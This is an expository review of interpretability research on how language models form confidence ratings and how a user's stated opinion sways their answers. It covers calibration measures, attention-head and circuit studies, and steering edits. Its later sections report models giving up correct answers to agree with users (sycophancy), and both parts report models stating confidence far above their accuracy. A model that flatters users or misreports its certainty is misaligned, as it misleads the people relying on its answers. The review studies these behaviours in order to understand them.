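Entropy neurons account for only part of token confidence, since any component that favours one token changes the entropy. In GPT-2 medium, removing normalisation disabled the entropy neurons and lowered the average entropy by about 12%. That figure is only a rough guide to their contribution, because removing normalisation may have affected confidence in other ways, and fine-tuning may have made up for some of their lost effect.

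Information about whether an answer is correct may be much less localised. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) removed 300 learned features one at a time, and the calibration error changed by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the best 50 to 300 features together didn't improve calibration, whereas the paper's own method improved it by more than 15 points. This fits a signal carried by many features, though removing a single feature would also have little effect if other features duplicated it.

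Editing an entropy neuron would therefore change how strongly the model expresses its uncertainty, but probably not how it estimates that uncertainty. The edit would affect all subjects where the neuron is active, much like a change in temperature. It might not explain or reverse the effects of post-training, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. It also would not necessarily change the confidence a model states in words, which in Gemma 3 27B depends only weakly on the token probabilities.

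## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

Most chat programs show only text, so users have to ask a model to find out how sure it is. The reply is a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Entropy neurons probably explain little of this stated confidence, so researchers have looked for its source elsewhere in the network.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it rates at 80% are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

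ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 40 of them right, then states 40% confidence in another 50 and gets 15 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 30% in the second. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

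A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful ratings. This model is right 55% of the time overall, so it could reach an ECE of zero by rating every answer at 55%, but the ratings would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.195 to about 0.25. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, so random ratings would score 0.5.

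Stated confidence is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared it with accuracy and token probabilities on the same questions. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. The worst cases were questions where accuracy was low and token probabilities were widely spread, but the model still gave a high rating.

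Sometimes, however, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared them on mathematics problems in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ECE was 0.68 to 0.75 for the token probability of the answer and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. This is probably because the models worked through each problem first. Once the working has led to an answer, the model will almost certainly write that answer, whether or not the working is correct.

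### Stored while answering or computed on request

A model might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when someone asks for it, or it might evaluate each answer as it generates it and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues call these accounts just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They tested both mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and repeated much of the work in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

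The main prompt shows a question and the answer Gemma gave earlier, followed by a line break. It then gives instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ends with a colon, where Gemma has to produce the rating. Attention heads can't read later positions, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions. If changing those activations changes the rating, Gemma did some of the computation for the rating before the instructions appeared.

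Gemma answered 77.4% of the trivia questions correctly. Its confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried limited information about whether its answers were correct.

Steering at the line break and at the colon moved the ratings, as described earlier. Steering at the last token of the answer also worked, but steering at the first token of the answer or just before it did not. Kumaran and colleagues then ran three further experiments on the activations:

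- **Patching.** They replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other prompts, which made Gemma's rating fall to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activation at one position and one layer.
- **Noising.** They left the answer intact and replaced the activation at one position and layer with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts.
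- **Swapping.** They took the activation from a prompt with a low rating and put it into one with a high rating, or the reverse.

| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Rating moves, most in layers 21–25 | No effect | Rating moves, most in layers 30–35 |
| Patching | 24.3% of confidence returns at layer 25 | −1.4% | Nearly all returns, after layer 30 |
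| Noising | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Rating moves towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 | No effect | Same pattern in later layers |

The line break therefore matters in layers 21 to 26, and the colon matters from about layer 30. The stored account predicts this order. The near-complete recovery at the colon is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model computes the rating directly from the final activation at that position.

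Swapping activations between prompts gives the best evidence that the line break holds confidence and not just a copy of the answer. An activation from another question could disrupt the rating because it belongs to the wrong question. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with similar ratings, and they matched donors to recipients by length. Swaps between prompts with high and low ratings moved the rating in the expected direction, by more than the control swaps disrupted it.

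In these experiments, Gemma evaluates an answer it reads, not one it is writing. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, since a given sequence of tokens produces the same activations either way. That is true only if the text before the answer is also the same. In their study it wasn't, because the prompt that produced the answers had the confidence instructions at the start.

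### Why the effects at the line break were partial

Restoring the line break recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence, and noising it disrupted the rating only partly, which suggests that Gemma does not store its confidence only there. Kumaran and colleagues say the disruption may have been partial because confidence is distributed across layers, so that ablating one layer leaves the contributions of the others intact. Alternatively, the network may have redundant routes that partly compensate for the damage. For the partial recovery, they point out that the averaged answer tokens were still corrupting every other position.

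Replacing the stream at layer 25 can't remove information that earlier layers have already passed from the line break to later tokens, or stop later layers from passing information from the answer to the line break again. To test these routes directly, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and counted how often the first token of the rating changed.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed |
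|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | about 10%, same as control |
| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the line break can still read it | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still read it | 40% |

When only the line break could read the last answer token, the share of changed ratings fell from 50% to 20%, so the line break can pass on much of the information by itself. Yet when later tokens couldn't read the line break, 80% of the ratings stayed the same. Redundancy would make the line break sufficient for much of the effect but mostly unnecessary, so these results favour the second explanation. They don't rule out the first, because a rating can lose much of its lead over the alternatives without changing.

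Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute confidence just in time, because blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. But more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the line break and the colon, and these can also attend to the answer, so some of the evaluation could happen there, after the request has begun. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings changed, which suggests that other tokens also contribute to the rating.

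A shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9, left fewer alternative routes for information. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect with the long prompt, but with the short one it changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Whether a single connection looks necessary can therefore depend on how many other tokens are in the prompt.

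The redundancy was clearer in Magistral, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Restoring the line break recovered much of the lost confidence, but noising the line break had no more effect than the control. Probes could read confidence better as the reasoning went on, and they did about as well at its last token as at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues think the colon can retrieve the information from the reasoning when the line break is missing. A researcher who ablated only single positions in a reasoning model would probably miss the role of the line break.

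### What the stored signal measures

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the rating reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just how probable the answer tokens were. Activations at the line break explain 38% of the variance on top of what the six token-probability measures explain. Interventions at the position just before the answer, which produces its first token, had no effect on the rating.

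This is good evidence against a plain readout of the token probabilities, but weaker evidence for an evaluation in any demanding sense. A model can express one answer in many ways, so each wording may have a low probability even when the model almost always gives that answer. A signal that tracked the answer's total probability across all its wordings would go beyond the six measures, but it would still reflect only what the model tends to say.

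*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, from models that process images as well as text. It blocked access to a growing share of the reasoning before the model rated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as the blocked share rose to 75%, but returned to its original level or above when all the reasoning was blocked. If the rating depended on the quality of the reasoning, blocking all of it should have lowered the rating. This result is compatible with the earlier findings if a rating depends mainly on how plausible the final answer looks, though the findings come from different kinds of model.

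### A circuit for overconfidence

Zhao and colleagues studied the last step, where the model turns what it has computed into a number. Their main models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt in which the true answer replaced the model's own. They measured the effect at the final position, just before the rating:

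score = average logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) − average logit of six low ratings (0 to 30)

Changes in this score correlated with changes in the number the model stated, at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only the errors where inserting the true answer lowered the score sharply. They left out errors where the score rose or hardly moved, because effects in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

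They then estimated the contribution of each connection between components. Qwen has 527,743 connections and Llama has 693,267, and the top 3,000 in each make up the circuit. With all other connections cut, circuits of 2,000 to 3,000 connections restored at least 70% of the difference between the two prompts. To measure completeness, they removed the top 3,000 from the intact network, which lowered the score by 74% to 79%.

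The 78.8% completeness discussed earlier came from Qwen on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Other results in the study give an estimate of the missing score on the second prompt. Inserting the true answer lowered the score by 8.5 in one experiment and by 7.1 in another. Removing the circuit lowered it by 7.9, so the circuit seems to account for nearly all of the difference between the prompts, and 78.8% understates its role.

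Zhao and colleagues also ranked whole components. For Qwen on PopQA, they replaced the top ten components' activations at the final position with those from the second prompt. The joint effect of 8.5 and the sum of 20.3 reported earlier come from this experiment.

The ten parts' joint effect is about as large as the effect of changing the answer itself, so together they carry more or less all of the signal by the time it reaches the final position. They probably form a chain in which cutting any major link does most of the damage, so the number ten is weak evidence of how many parts the model needs.

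### Calibration gains

Zhao and colleagues tried two edits to the ten parts to correct the overconfidence. One replaced each part's output at the final position with its average output on prompts containing the true answer. The other steered each part's output by subtracting a multiple of its average difference between the prompts. They estimated both edits from overconfident errors and applied them to every question. The table shows the ECE, using the best of several steering strengths. It also includes Platt scaling for comparison, an older method that leaves the model unchanged and fits a curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right.

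| Model and question set | Before | Averages inserted | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | not reported |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | not reported |

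Steering lowered the error in every case, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But Platt scaling did better in all four reported comparisons. Zhao and colleagues treat the improvement as further evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence, and don't claim that steering beats methods like Platt scaling.

This is fairly weak evidence of that kind. The models were overconfident on all three question sets, so almost any edit that lowered their ratings would have reduced the ECE. The best result came from inserting averages for Llama on PopQA, which gave an ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.063 for steering at a strength of 0.5. But the Brier score was worse, at 0.161 instead of 0.146. The ratings matched overall accuracy better but separated right answers from wrong ones less well, much like the invented model that rates everything at 55%.

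A more selective edit might avoid this. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) changes attention heads only when a probe classifies an answer as wrong but confident, and leaves the other ratings unchanged.

### How compact the circuit is

Zhao and colleagues describe the circuit as compact, which is true for connections but less so for components. In Qwen on PopQA, nine of the top ten components are whole MLP layers, a quarter of the model's 36. In Llama, eight are, and together they contain 65,536 neurons. In the larger Qwen model on NQOpen, the top ten components are the last ten of its 28 MLP layers, so they include every neuron in those layers. Only a concentration curve for neurons could show how many of them matter.

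Late layers might also rank highly for any output. Zhao and colleagues partly tested this by using the same method and questions to find the circuit that retrieves the factual answer. The two circuits shared three of their top ten components, an overlap of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overconfidence circuit is therefore more than a list of components that matter for any output, though comparing it with random sets of late MLP layers would be a stricter test.

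The component tests also cover only the final position, where the model produces its rating, so they favour components that are active there. In Llama, several early MLP layers ranked among the top ten, yet replacing their activations at the final position changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers merely relay the signal. The layers may instead act at the answer tokens, which this test doesn't cover.

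The choice of errors also limits the claim. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on errors where inserting the true answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with more attention heads and none of the first circuit's top ten. They take this as a sign that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also means at least two sets of parts affect the same rating, so stated confidence as a whole is less localised than either circuit alone.

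Losing the model's own answer apparently lowers the rating, whatever replaces it, and the circuit does not respond specifically to truth. In one example, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers also tried a paraphrase of the truth ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across the selected errors in Qwen, the average score fell by 8.5 for the true answer, 8.2 for the paraphrase, 7.7 for the plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for the unrelated phrase. The search with plausible wrong answers found the same ten components as the original search.

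### Many sources and fewer late parts

Kumaran and colleagues found that several positions and layers can carry the confidence signal, while Zhao and colleagues found that a limited set of late parts carries nearly all of it. Both findings can be right because the studies examined different stages. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tokens of an answer supply 10 units of evidence that it is right. The line break gathers 6 of these, the instruction tokens gather 4, and one late layer turns the total into a rating. Ablating the line break removes at most 6 units, and fewer if the instruction tokens can gather some of the evidence it would have gathered. Ablating the late layer removes all 10. In the same network, the first test suggests a distributed mechanism and the second a local one.

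The layers roughly fit this picture. In Gemma, the line break matters about a third of the way through the network, and the colon matters from about halfway. The main parts of Zhao and colleagues' circuit in Qwen are in the last third. The exact depths can't be compared closely, because the models and prompts differ.

The studies seem to disagree more about what the rating means. Kumaran and colleagues describe a self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that is largely insensitive to correctness. Both descriptions could hold if the rating reflects how well an answer fits the model's stored knowledge. When that knowledge is wrong, the model's own answer fits best, and the true answer fits as badly as any other. Zhao and colleagues selected errors of this kind. Kumaran and colleagues tested right and wrong answers together, so a judgement of fit would often agree with the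 truth.

It is not yet known whether the evidence behind the rating comes from a few parts of the model or many. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) looked at a related signal, the model's preference for one answer over another before it writes the answer. A probe could read that preference best from certain attention heads, but those heads had no consistently larger effect than random heads. This suggests that many heads carry the signal, though it concerns the choice of an answer and not the confidence in it.

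### Uncertainty as a direction

A model can also express doubt by hedging, as in "I'm not sure, but maybe Bournemouth". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single direction controls how much a model hedges. The researchers used a separate language model to score how decisive the answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sounded. At each layer, they took the average activation at the last token of questions that got hedged answers and subtracted the average for questions that got decisive ones. Adding the resulting directions increased hedging, and subtracting them reduced it. Directions from one question set also worked on two others.

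The result is local only in the number of directions, one per layer. Ji and colleagues added them at every token and in several layers, so the experiment doesn't locate the mechanism in particular layers or positions. Other directions might work too, as with any steering result.

Ji and colleagues compared hedging with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same and calculated the entropy of the groups. The entropy is highest, at log 10 or 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning. The average correlation was 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Some of the low figures are misleading, because ten answers of "I don't know" have a semantic entropy of zero even though they express great doubt. Llama-3.1-8B consistently declined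 to answer 31% of the questions in PopQA, where the correlation was 0.05.

The researchers then added the direction when they detected a likely false answer, using more of it the further semantic entropy exceeded hedging. Confident false answers fell by about 30% on average, partly because the models refused more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 19% to 28%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. In the same model, random directions of similar strength produced about three quarters of the chosen direction's reduction on TriviaQA, but only 36% to 40% on the other two question sets. The choice of direction therefore matters, but some of the benefit comes from disturbing the model when it is about to give a false answer.

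Numerical confidence ratings also have a direction in the model's activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar used one probe to predict how often the model would solve a problem and another to predict the rating it would give. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

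That conclusion may be too strong. The probes used different prompts, one asking for a solution and the other only for a rating, and the model had no answer to evaluate when it gave its rating. When Miao and Ungar instead took differences of averages under the rating prompt, the cosine reached 0.26, so the rating has some relation to accuracy.

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning contaminating the confidence signal. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The reasoning therefore can't explain the change, though the instruction to solve the problem may.

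They also set a separate steering strength for each question so that the rating would match the accuracy their probe predicted. This lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B. Because the steering aimed to match the probe's predictions, the low error mostly shows that the probe is well calibrated, and a developer could display its estimate instead of the rating.

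The steering shows that the rating direction affects the output and isn't limited to tuned models. Pretraining had already produced the direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and that direction also worked in the instruction-tuned version, where it lowered the average rating from 88 to 11 or raised it to 96.

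## How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Suppose a model correctly answers C (Jupiter) to the earlier question about the planet with the shortest day, but answers B (Saturn) when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The remark and the answer are at different token positions, and only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry the opinion towards the answer. Researchers have tried to find out how many heads do this, in which layers, and what information they carry.

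### What a stated opinion does

A user's opinion changes many answers even when it comes with no argument. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed such an opinion before questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The opinion always named a wrong option, picked at random. Seven open models, each with around 7 billion parameters, chose that option on 63.7% of questions on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates overstate how often the models gave up a correct answer, because they include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

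Users' claims of expertise had little effect on how often models agreed with them. Within any one model, the agreement rate varied by no more than 4.4 points between users who introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates and experts in the subject. Wang and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the three kinds of user largely overlapped, and concluded that models don't encode a user's authority.

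That conclusion looks too general. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people with different levels of expertise. Three models, including the Llama-3.1-8B that Wang and Li's team also tested, followed the hints more readily the more authority the person seemed to have. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent commercial models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family. These models adopted a wrong answer far more often from a credible outside source than from the user, and they did so more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher.

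The results may differ because the experts in the first study vouched for themselves. Small changes in wording clearly matter, since both Wang and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had more influence when presented as the user's own view than as a third party's.

### The layer where the answers separate

To find out when the answer forms, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. This method applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, which shows what token the model would favour if it stopped there. From the logits of the four letters they computed a score for each option:

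score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

If the logits for A to D are 1, 3, 4 and 0, then C scores 1 and B scores 0.75.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the suggested one had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The runs separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion and the suggested answer pulled ahead if it did. In the run with the opinion, the correct answer never gained a clear lead, so the opinion seems to stop the model from settling on that answer. This makes "override", the term Wang and colleagues use for the effect on learned knowledge, slightly misleading.

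They also compared the full next-token predictions that the logit lens gives in the two runs. The predictions hardly differed until the late layers, and differed most at around layer 23. They infer that the model goes through two stages, first a shift in preference and then a deeper change in its representations. However, both measures come from the logit lens, so the delay may only mean that the predictions for the four letters change before those for the rest of the vocabulary.

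The logit lens also misses information that doesn't yet point towards an output token. A signal meaning "the user prefers the second option" could be present in the residual stream for several layers without affecting either measure. The late separation therefore shows when the answer becomes visible to the lens, but the user's opinion could have entered the stream earlier.

### The label-swap control

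Chen and colleagues added a third run that swaps the letters of two options and includes no opinion. This separated the arrival of the user's opinion from the model's choice of an answer.

| Run | Options | User's remark | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A Mars, B Saturn, C Jupiter, D Neptune | none | C |
| Opinion | A Mars, B Saturn, C Jupiter, D Neptune | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B |
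| Label swap | A Mars, C Saturn, B Jupiter, D Neptune | none | B |

The answer changes from C to B in both of the lower rows. In the label-swap run, B is correct, so the change only reflects the model finding Jupiter and reporting its letter as usual. An effect that appears in the opinion run but not in the label-swap run probably comes from the opinion.

The researchers patched the residual stream at the final position of the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. They then measured how much of the difference between the runs each patch recovered, using the logit of C minus the logit of B.

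In the label-swap run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16, then recovered more than 66% of the gap within two layers. The final position therefore holds no usable answer before layer 17. In the opinion run, recovery began at around layer 12. By then the final position held something that would later push the model towards B, although the logit lens still gave the four options roughly equal chances. Chen and colleagues found the same order in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the answer appears at layer 18 of 32, and in Gemma-2-9B-it, where it appears at layer 28 of 42.

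These results come from questions selected from a pool of 2,476 in science, medicine and engineering. The researchers kept a question if the model followed the correct answer however the option letters or texts were swapped, but switched after at least one of the three possible wrong opinions. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that met the first condition also met the second. For each question, the researchers used the wrong option that moved the model most. The experiment therefore shows how an opinion overrides an answer the model knows fairly well. The process could be different when the model is close to guessing.

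### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Patching single heads at the final position revealed two groups. One group, the heads from layer 17 on, affected both the opinion run and the label-swap run, and a head's effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85). Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these answer retrieval heads, because they seem to fetch whichever answer the model is going to give, right or wrong.

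A few heads in earlier layers, the opinion heads, had a large effect in the opinion run and almost none in the label-swap run. The correlation between the two runs across all early heads was only 0.26, but this is weak evidence on its own because the early heads have hardly any effect in the label-swap run to correlate with. The large effect of some early heads once the user has stated an opinion is better evidence.

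Probes on the heads' outputs support the division. In the plain run, a probe could decode the correct answer from the retrieval heads but not clearly from the opinion heads. In the opinion run, it could decode the user's suggested answer from both. The opinion heads therefore appear to carry only the user's opinion.

The choice of comparison run determines which heads a study finds. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) contrasted correct opinions with incorrect ones and found attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues suspect those heads track truth more than opinion.

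Disabling one opinion head in Llama restored up to 44% of the correct answers that the opinion had overturned. Disabling any single head lowered accuracy on plain questions by no more than 6 points. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. Patching more heads made little further difference. A local mechanism should produce this pattern of a steep drop followed by little change.

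The signal is spread over more heads in the other two models.

| Model | Heads in the model | Correct answers restored by disabling the best single head | Sycophantic answers left after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 44% | 13.5% with 4 heads |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 16.0% | 18.6% with 10 heads |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 17.8% | 23.0% with 10 heads, 13.1% with 20 |

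A result from Llama alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how compact the mechanism usually is. In Mistral and Gemma, no single head accounts for more than a modest part of the effect, so a developer would have to edit a group of heads. Still, ten heads are 1% of the heads in Mistral and twenty are 3% of those in Gemma, so the signal is far from being spread across the entire network.

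The curves probably make the mechanism look somewhat more compact than it is. They record only which answer ranks first, so removing just half of the push toward the user's opinion can count as a complete success. They also cover only the final position, so they would miss a head that acts at an earlier token. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a random set of early heads, although the small loss of accuracy on plain questions is some evidence against general damage to the model.

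The opinion heads don't depend on answer letters. The researchers repeated the experiment in Llama on TriviaQA, a set of free-form questions, using the model's own next-best guess as the user's wrong opinion. The early heads' effects correlated at 0.85 with their effects on the multiple-choice questions, and eight of the top ten heads were the same. Eight of the top ten also stayed the same when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly. Most of these heads already respond to a stated answer in the base model.

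### How a late head picks its option

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe the retrieval stage in more detail. They gave four open models a factual question and, before the options, a passage arguing for a wrong answer, such as a logical or emotional appeal. They then replaced one component's output at a time with its output from a run that had a neutral sentence instead of the passage. In each model, replacing the output of one or a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the correct answer, while replacing the output of MLP layers restored far less. In Llama 3, the head with the strongest effect was head 24 in layer 17, the same layer where retrieval begins in Llama-3.1-8B.

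Each of these heads, which Sun and colleagues call decision heads, mainly copies the option it attends to. The option tokens already carry a code that identifies them, and the head passes that code on almost unchanged. Changing where the head attends is therefore enough to change the answer.

A head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key:

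attention score of an option = query at the final position · key of the option

Suppose C scores 3 and B scores 1. C then gets 88% of the attention the two options share. If B's score rises to 5, B gets 88% instead and the head copies B.

An opinion could raise B's score by changing either the query or the key. In the persuasion study, it mainly changed the keys. Heads in shallower layers read the persuasive keywords and changed a single feature of the option tokens that controls how much attention each option attracts. Opinion heads, by contrast, write at the final position, which supplies the query.

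The order of the prompt probably explains part of this difference. A token can only carry information from earlier tokens, so a passage before the options can alter their keys, but an opinion after them can't. In the two-turn test by Chen and colleagues, the opinion came after the options and mostly the same opinion heads carried it, so those heads can work even when the options' keys don't change. A developer who blocked only one of these routes might leave the other open.

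### Steering the middle layers

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the best place to intervene in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their prompts, the user only expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") and didn't suggest another answer, so the attention heads they found may not be ones that carry a user's opinion.

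Researchers fitted probes to distinguish dialogues where the model gave up a correct answer from those where it kept one. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the output of an MLP layer. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. The probes may partly detect something simpler than deference, such as an apology, because models that give in often start with one and accuracy was already high in early layers.

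The researchers then steered against the probe directions in each type of component. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong after the user challenged them.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe directions in MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
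| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Attention heads were the best place to steer in both models. Steering there had an effect of 27 points in Llama, although random directions produced 9 of those, and only 6 points in Gemma. On MMLU questions, steering lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0% to 44.4%, a slightly larger drop than before. It lowered Llama's only from 63.9% to 58.8%, and a simple instruction did about as well (58.3%).

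Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose by 11 points, but the study's figures imply that only about 5 of those points came from correct answers that survived the challenge. The other 6 came from wrong first answers that the model corrected, which is useful but isn't resistance to deference.

This evidence favours attention heads over other types of component, but it is weaker on which heads matter. Genadi and colleagues chose heads by probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch studied a truthfulness method that chooses heads the same way, and found that random heads could often do as well. A stricter test would steer the same number of other heads, using directions optimised for those heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) gives some independent support, because it used patching to find heads related to sycophancy in Llama-2-13B. The effects were small, at 5.1% and 3.8% for the two heads it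 singles out in that model.

### The claim that one matrix is enough

A much stronger claim of localisation comes from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, a single weight matrix in one MLP layer mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven open instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Within that matrix, the effect comes from the dominant singular subspace, meaning its strongest channel or channels. Any matrix is a sum of such channels:

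W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel measures how far the input points along v, multiplies the result by a strength s, and writes it along u. Compressing the dominant channel means reducing the largest s, and amplifying it means increasing that s.

Compression lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 percentage points in the ten models. Amplification raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts, but this increase is hard to interpret because neutral prompts contain no opinion to defer to. The edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure from the model's weights, where the tendency to comply seemed to be spread over many channels.

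*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a companion paper by Noël, selects the layer from the weights alone, before any test of behaviour. This is a clear strength of the method because it guards against trying edits everywhere and reporting the best one.

The main worry is that editing a matrix's strongest channel could disrupt much more than deference, and a damaged model also agrees less with the user. If a model that agrees 90% of the time starts choosing at random between two answers, its agreement rate falls to 50%. The companion paper reports that strong compression does affect other abilities. But in one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, which random damage is unlikely to do.

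A fair control would be an edit that disrupts the network equally but leaves the chosen channel alone. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows how to build one for a related kind of weight edit. It scales random noise to match the real edit on the typical size of the activations and the variance of the logits, and rejects any draw that is off by more than 5% on either measure. Noël's abstracts give no figures for such a comparison. Without them, the ten-of-eleven result is better evidence that editing one matrix can reduce deference than that deference happens in that matrix.

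Quite different edits also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, roughly one in ten million. They chose weights from across the network whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely while hardly affecting ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new wordings, and performance on standard tests stayed close to normal. The standard tests were easy to pass, though, because removing random weights of similar size also did little harm.

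A search for relevant features suggests that sycophancy is less localised. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) ranked learned features in two Gemma-2 models by how much a sycophancy probe relied on them. It took about 3% of the features, from several layers, to account for 20% of the probe's total reliance. This doesn't contradict the single-matrix claim, because a probe can rely on features that the model doesn't use, but it is another reason not to infer from a successful edit how many parts are involved.

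### One route or several

Much of this could still describe a single route. In Llama-3.1-8B, opinion heads in roughly layers 12 to 16 would carry the user's preference to the final position. Retrieval heads from layer 17 on would use it to select an option and copy its letter, and the remaining layers would strengthen that choice. The logit lens would show the answers separating only once the retrieval heads act, as Wang and Li's team found. The heads that Genadi and colleagues steered are harder to place on this route, because the user in that study never named an answer for an opinion head to carry.

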